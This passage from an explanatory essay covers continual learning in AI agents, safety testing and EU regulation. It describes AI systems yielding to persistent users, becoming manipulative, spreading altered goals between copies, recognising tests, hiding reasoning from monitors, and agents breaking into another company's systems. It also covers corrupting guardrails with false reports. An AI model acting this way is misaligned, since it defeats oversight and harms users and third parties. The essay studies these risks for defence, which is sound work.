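and uses the rule only if a low percentile of that distribution exceeds a threshold. Take the fifth percentile and a threshold of 0.7 as an illustration. A rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has been right every time, but its fifth percentile is only 0.22. It needs eight supporting cases to pass, at 0.72. The developer can set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

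Broad rules fail when similar cases have different answers, as with the meeting time and the insurance details. LiSA also writes narrow rules for such cases, with separate rules for each answer.

Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three collections of privacy and safety decisions. They scored the guardrail from 0 to 1, deducting marks for allowing harmful actions and for blocking legitimate ones. The score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed a random 20% of the reports, the score reached 0.917 with the threshold and 0.854 without it.

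Reports from real users would be less helpful than the simulated ones. The simulation supplied corrections for the guardrail's mistakes, while BlenderBot 3's users flagged only a small fraction of its inappropriate replies. Random errors are also easier to outvote than the same false report sent eight times by a group of people. The narrow rules seem even more vulnerable to false reports, because LiSA shows them to the guardrail without applying the threshold.

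Even so, this is the easiest of the three systems to supervise, because an administrator can read every rule, delete a bad one, and test the guardrail with the exact rules it will use in operation.

### Why a test at release expires

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2026, Fazl Barez describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. After release, it keeps learning from its users through changes to its weights.

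Some of those users are security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons, and CodeBot becomes better at exploiting the flaws, although nobody intended it. Others object when CodeBot refuses a request. Most of them are honest, so a model trained on user satisfaction will learn that giving in usually pleases people. If 95 of every 100 people who object have a legitimate purpose, CodeBot will be rewarded for yielding to objections in general, and the other five can get what they want by objecting too. After six months, neither of the testers' findings is reliable.

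Barez stresses that harmful notes are easy to delete, while nobody can reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights. This is true, but it may make notes seem safer than they are. Shao and colleagues halved a coding agent's refusal rate with notes alone, all of which came from ordinary work.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests, but a system that learns from everything will also learn from being tested. Barez suggests several additions:

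- a limit on how far the system may drift from the version that testers examined, with a new test when it reaches the limit
- detailed records of what it learned
- a separation between the parts that hold safe behaviour and the parts that learn
- regular checks on whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal still exist

The last of these would be valuable because a mechanism might weaken before the behaviour changes. It is also the furthest from being usable, since researchers' current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model does not change.

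### How an agent's goals might shift

Barez focuses mostly on skills and refusals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's goals could also change.

The most straightforward risk is that the agent's work rewards bad behaviour. A developer can remove exercises that teach dishonesty from a model's training, but cannot control what happens in every workplace. People paid by the hour may become less honest about their hours, and an agent that learns from sales figures could similarly become manipulative. In one experiment the post cites, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while hiding the signs that an AI had written it.

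An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. It may notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, decide that one always comes first, and save that conclusion, which a model without memory would lose when the conversation ends. The post compares this to people who start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, caring mainly about total welfare. It acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether agents will reflect on their highest goals at all.

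The remaining route is spreading from one copy to another. If a thousand copies share one memory, a conclusion that one writes down can influence all the others. A goal that includes influencing later copies is more likely to spread this way, because agents with that goal have a reason to write it down.

There is good evidence that training on narrow tasks can change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, but the second and third routes are largely conjecture. All three are less worrying if the updates are readable and the agent can't become arbitrarily different from the version that testers examined. Readable updates could also improve supervision, since a monitor could inspect what an agent chose to remember as well as what it did. But an agent could copy text notes elsewhere far more easily than its weights.

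Developers sometimes remove dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from a model's training text. Continual learning also weakens this safeguard, because an agent can pick up the same material after release. A malicious user could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time, and a filter that checks each piece separately might let them all through.

### Testing where copies end up

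Testing every agent after every change is impractical if millions of users each have their own version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how agents change as they learn. Before release, testers would place many copies in a sandbox, let them learn from long series of interactions, and pause the learning at intervals to test each copy. Because learning is off during the tests, the copies can't learn from them. The results show how copies tend to turn out, and provide data for training a monitor to forecast how a particular agent will develop.

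In a hypothetical example, a developer could test an agent that handles refunds for online shops and keeps notes on past cases. The developer makes 300 identical copies and gives each one 26 simulated weeks of customers. At the end of every week, the developer pauses each copy's learning and gives it 200 refund requests that the shop's rules forbid. A copy fails if it approves more than 5% of these requests in the final week.

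| Simulated customers | Copies | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0 |
| Persistent complainers | 100 | 12 |
| People trying to corrupt the agent's notes | 100 | 40 |

All 300 copies would have scored equally well on a test at release. The table shows that ordinary customers are fairly safe and that complaints alone can wear the agent down. Although no copies failed with ordinary customers, the rule of three implies that up to 3% might still do so, which would be 300 shops if 10,000 used the agent.

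The developer then looks for an early sign of failure. Among the copies that met complainers, 15 were approving at least 2% of forbidden refunds by the fourth week, and 10 of these later failed. Only two of the other 85 did. Pausing the learning of any copy that had reached 2% by week four would have caught 10 of the 12 failures, but would also have paused five copies that did not go on to fail.

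However, 2% of 200 requests is only four mistakes, so a copy with a true error rate of 1% would make four or more by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 requests and the same 2% limit, it would reach the limit less than one time in 200, but the whole test would need 7.8 million requests. After release, the developer could save money by testing a random sample of real agents along with those that the forecast marks as risky.

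Pacchiardi and colleagues point out two ways this approach could fail. One is that small differences in experience might grow until forecasts are useless, as happens in weather forecasting. If a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two copies doubled every week, it would be 6.4 points after six weeks. The developer can test for this by giving two copies the same customers in a slightly different order. The test proves that the problem exists if a pair ends up far apart, but it can't rule the problem out, however many pairs stay close together.

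An agent might also have several stable, self-reinforcing ways of behaving. An agent that has noted ten generous refunds will find those notes when the next case arrives, and may grant an eleventh. If all 100 copies tested with ordinary customers became consistently strict, the test would not show which sequence of customers makes an agent generous. A hostile user could search for that sequence after release.

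Neither problem is inevitable, and experiments could settle how serious each one is for today's agents. The proposal's most useful advice may be to choose learning methods that are easy to forecast. A developer could limit how much experience an agent accumulates before somebody checks it, or have learning stop automatically when forecasts begin to go wrong. Both measures would slow improvement, but the developer could relax them as the forecasts proved accurate.

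### Agents that recognise the test

The refund example assumes that copies in the sandbox behave as they would in a shop. Composer 2's research lead said the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, says models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. In the CodeBot story, testers' questions are more formal and systematic than ordinary ones, and the assistant learns to be careful when questions have that style. A continual learner has more chances than a frozen model to pick up such differences, because it keeps training on both kinds of conversation.

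Testers used to have some hope of telling from a model's written reasoning whether it suspected a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

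An agent's memory can also help it tell a test from real use. After months of work, its notes are full of half-finished jobs and references to earlier events, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that testers can invent a history with such long chains of cause and effect. A test that used real notes would be harder for the agent to recognize. OpenAI already tests new models on the last turn of past conversations, and a developer could copy a working agent's memory, with its owner's permission, and test the copy. This would only be possible after some agents had been in use for months, so it suits a staged rollout better than a first release.

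### Harm before release

A sandbox also protects the public only if nothing gets out of it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that tests just before release suit products that mainly endanger the customer, such as toys and cars. It lists other dangers that begin earlier: thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could secretly misuse it, and an agent could pursue its own goals while the company is still training it or using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test.

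The risk of theft is particularly hard to reverse, because somebody can steal a model's weights for as long as they exist, even if the company withdraws the model from the public or stops its staff from using it. METR therefore recommends forecasting dangerous abilities before training, testing for them before widespread internal use, and monitoring what happens inside the company. It still regards tests before public release as necessary.

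Sandboxes for continual learners need the same care. In the refund example, the developer deliberately produced 40 copies with corrupted notes, which do little harm in a refund agent. A similar test of whether a model can learn to make weapons or attack computers would produce copies that nobody should be able to steal. The developer would need to keep them off the internet and delete them and their notes after the test.

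### Rules for a product that is never finished

Laws usually treat an AI model as a product with fixed abilities. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, notes that some rules in Europe and California apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a rough measure of ability. The measure becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities while in use, and there may eventually be as many different models as users.

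Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes care that its model does not discriminate by race, and a second company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent had little chance of understanding the change they caused, and the developer, which understands such changes, did not control this one. Regulators could respond by monitoring individual copies, which would threaten users' privacy, or by regulating how developers let their models change. The second option seems better where the developer runs the learning system, because the developer chose the learning method and can see many copies at once.

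Patel, by contrast, argues that governments should not lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year and a law built around release would soon be out of date. If governments want to check AI companies, Patel would prefer inspections every month or quarter.

Regular inspections are a good idea, but fixed dates are a poor way to schedule them. CLaaS changed a model's behaviour drastically within 100 conversations, which a busy service might have in a minute. A rule could instead require a new test after a certain amount of learning or measured drift, and leave the details to guidance that regulators can revise.

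Another of Patel's predictions weakens the case for delaying release. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a company would lose four months of learning during such a gap, and a competitor with a worse model could catch up by releasing earlier. Patel also expects companies to offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to deny the best models to those who refuse. A company that trained its agent longer in private would then be at a serious disadvantage, which only a rule that also applied to its competitors would remove.

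### The European Union's rules for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that learn after release, but only for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. Developers of these systems must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data that the system learns from later. For example, if a hiring agent rejects everyone from one college, its later data will include no successful hires from that college to correct the bias.

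A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. The Act exempts changes planned in advance only if the original assessment covered them. A developer would find it hard to predict what a language-model agent will learn, but could more easily promise that certain measurements will stay within limits. Tests like the one on refund agents could show whether such a promise is realistic.

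None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that other safety laws already cover will now apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

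Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the December 2027 date will have to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how much an older agent that changes every day could learn before the rules applied to it, because the exception for planned changes refers to an original assessment, which such an agent may never have had.

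The Act also requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where developers can train and test a system under official supervision before release. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Developers who follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act but remain liable for harm to other people.

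Developers can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Under the 2024 text, they need an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. Developers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Orrick notes that the 2026 law amended the provisions on both sandboxes and real-world tests. The time limit protects participants, but an agent that goes wrong only after accumulating notes for more than a year would pass the test.

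The AI Act mostly does not cover private testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that the Act still exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Tests in real conditions are not exempt, but tests that keep an agent on a company's own computers generally are, even if the agent could break out of them.
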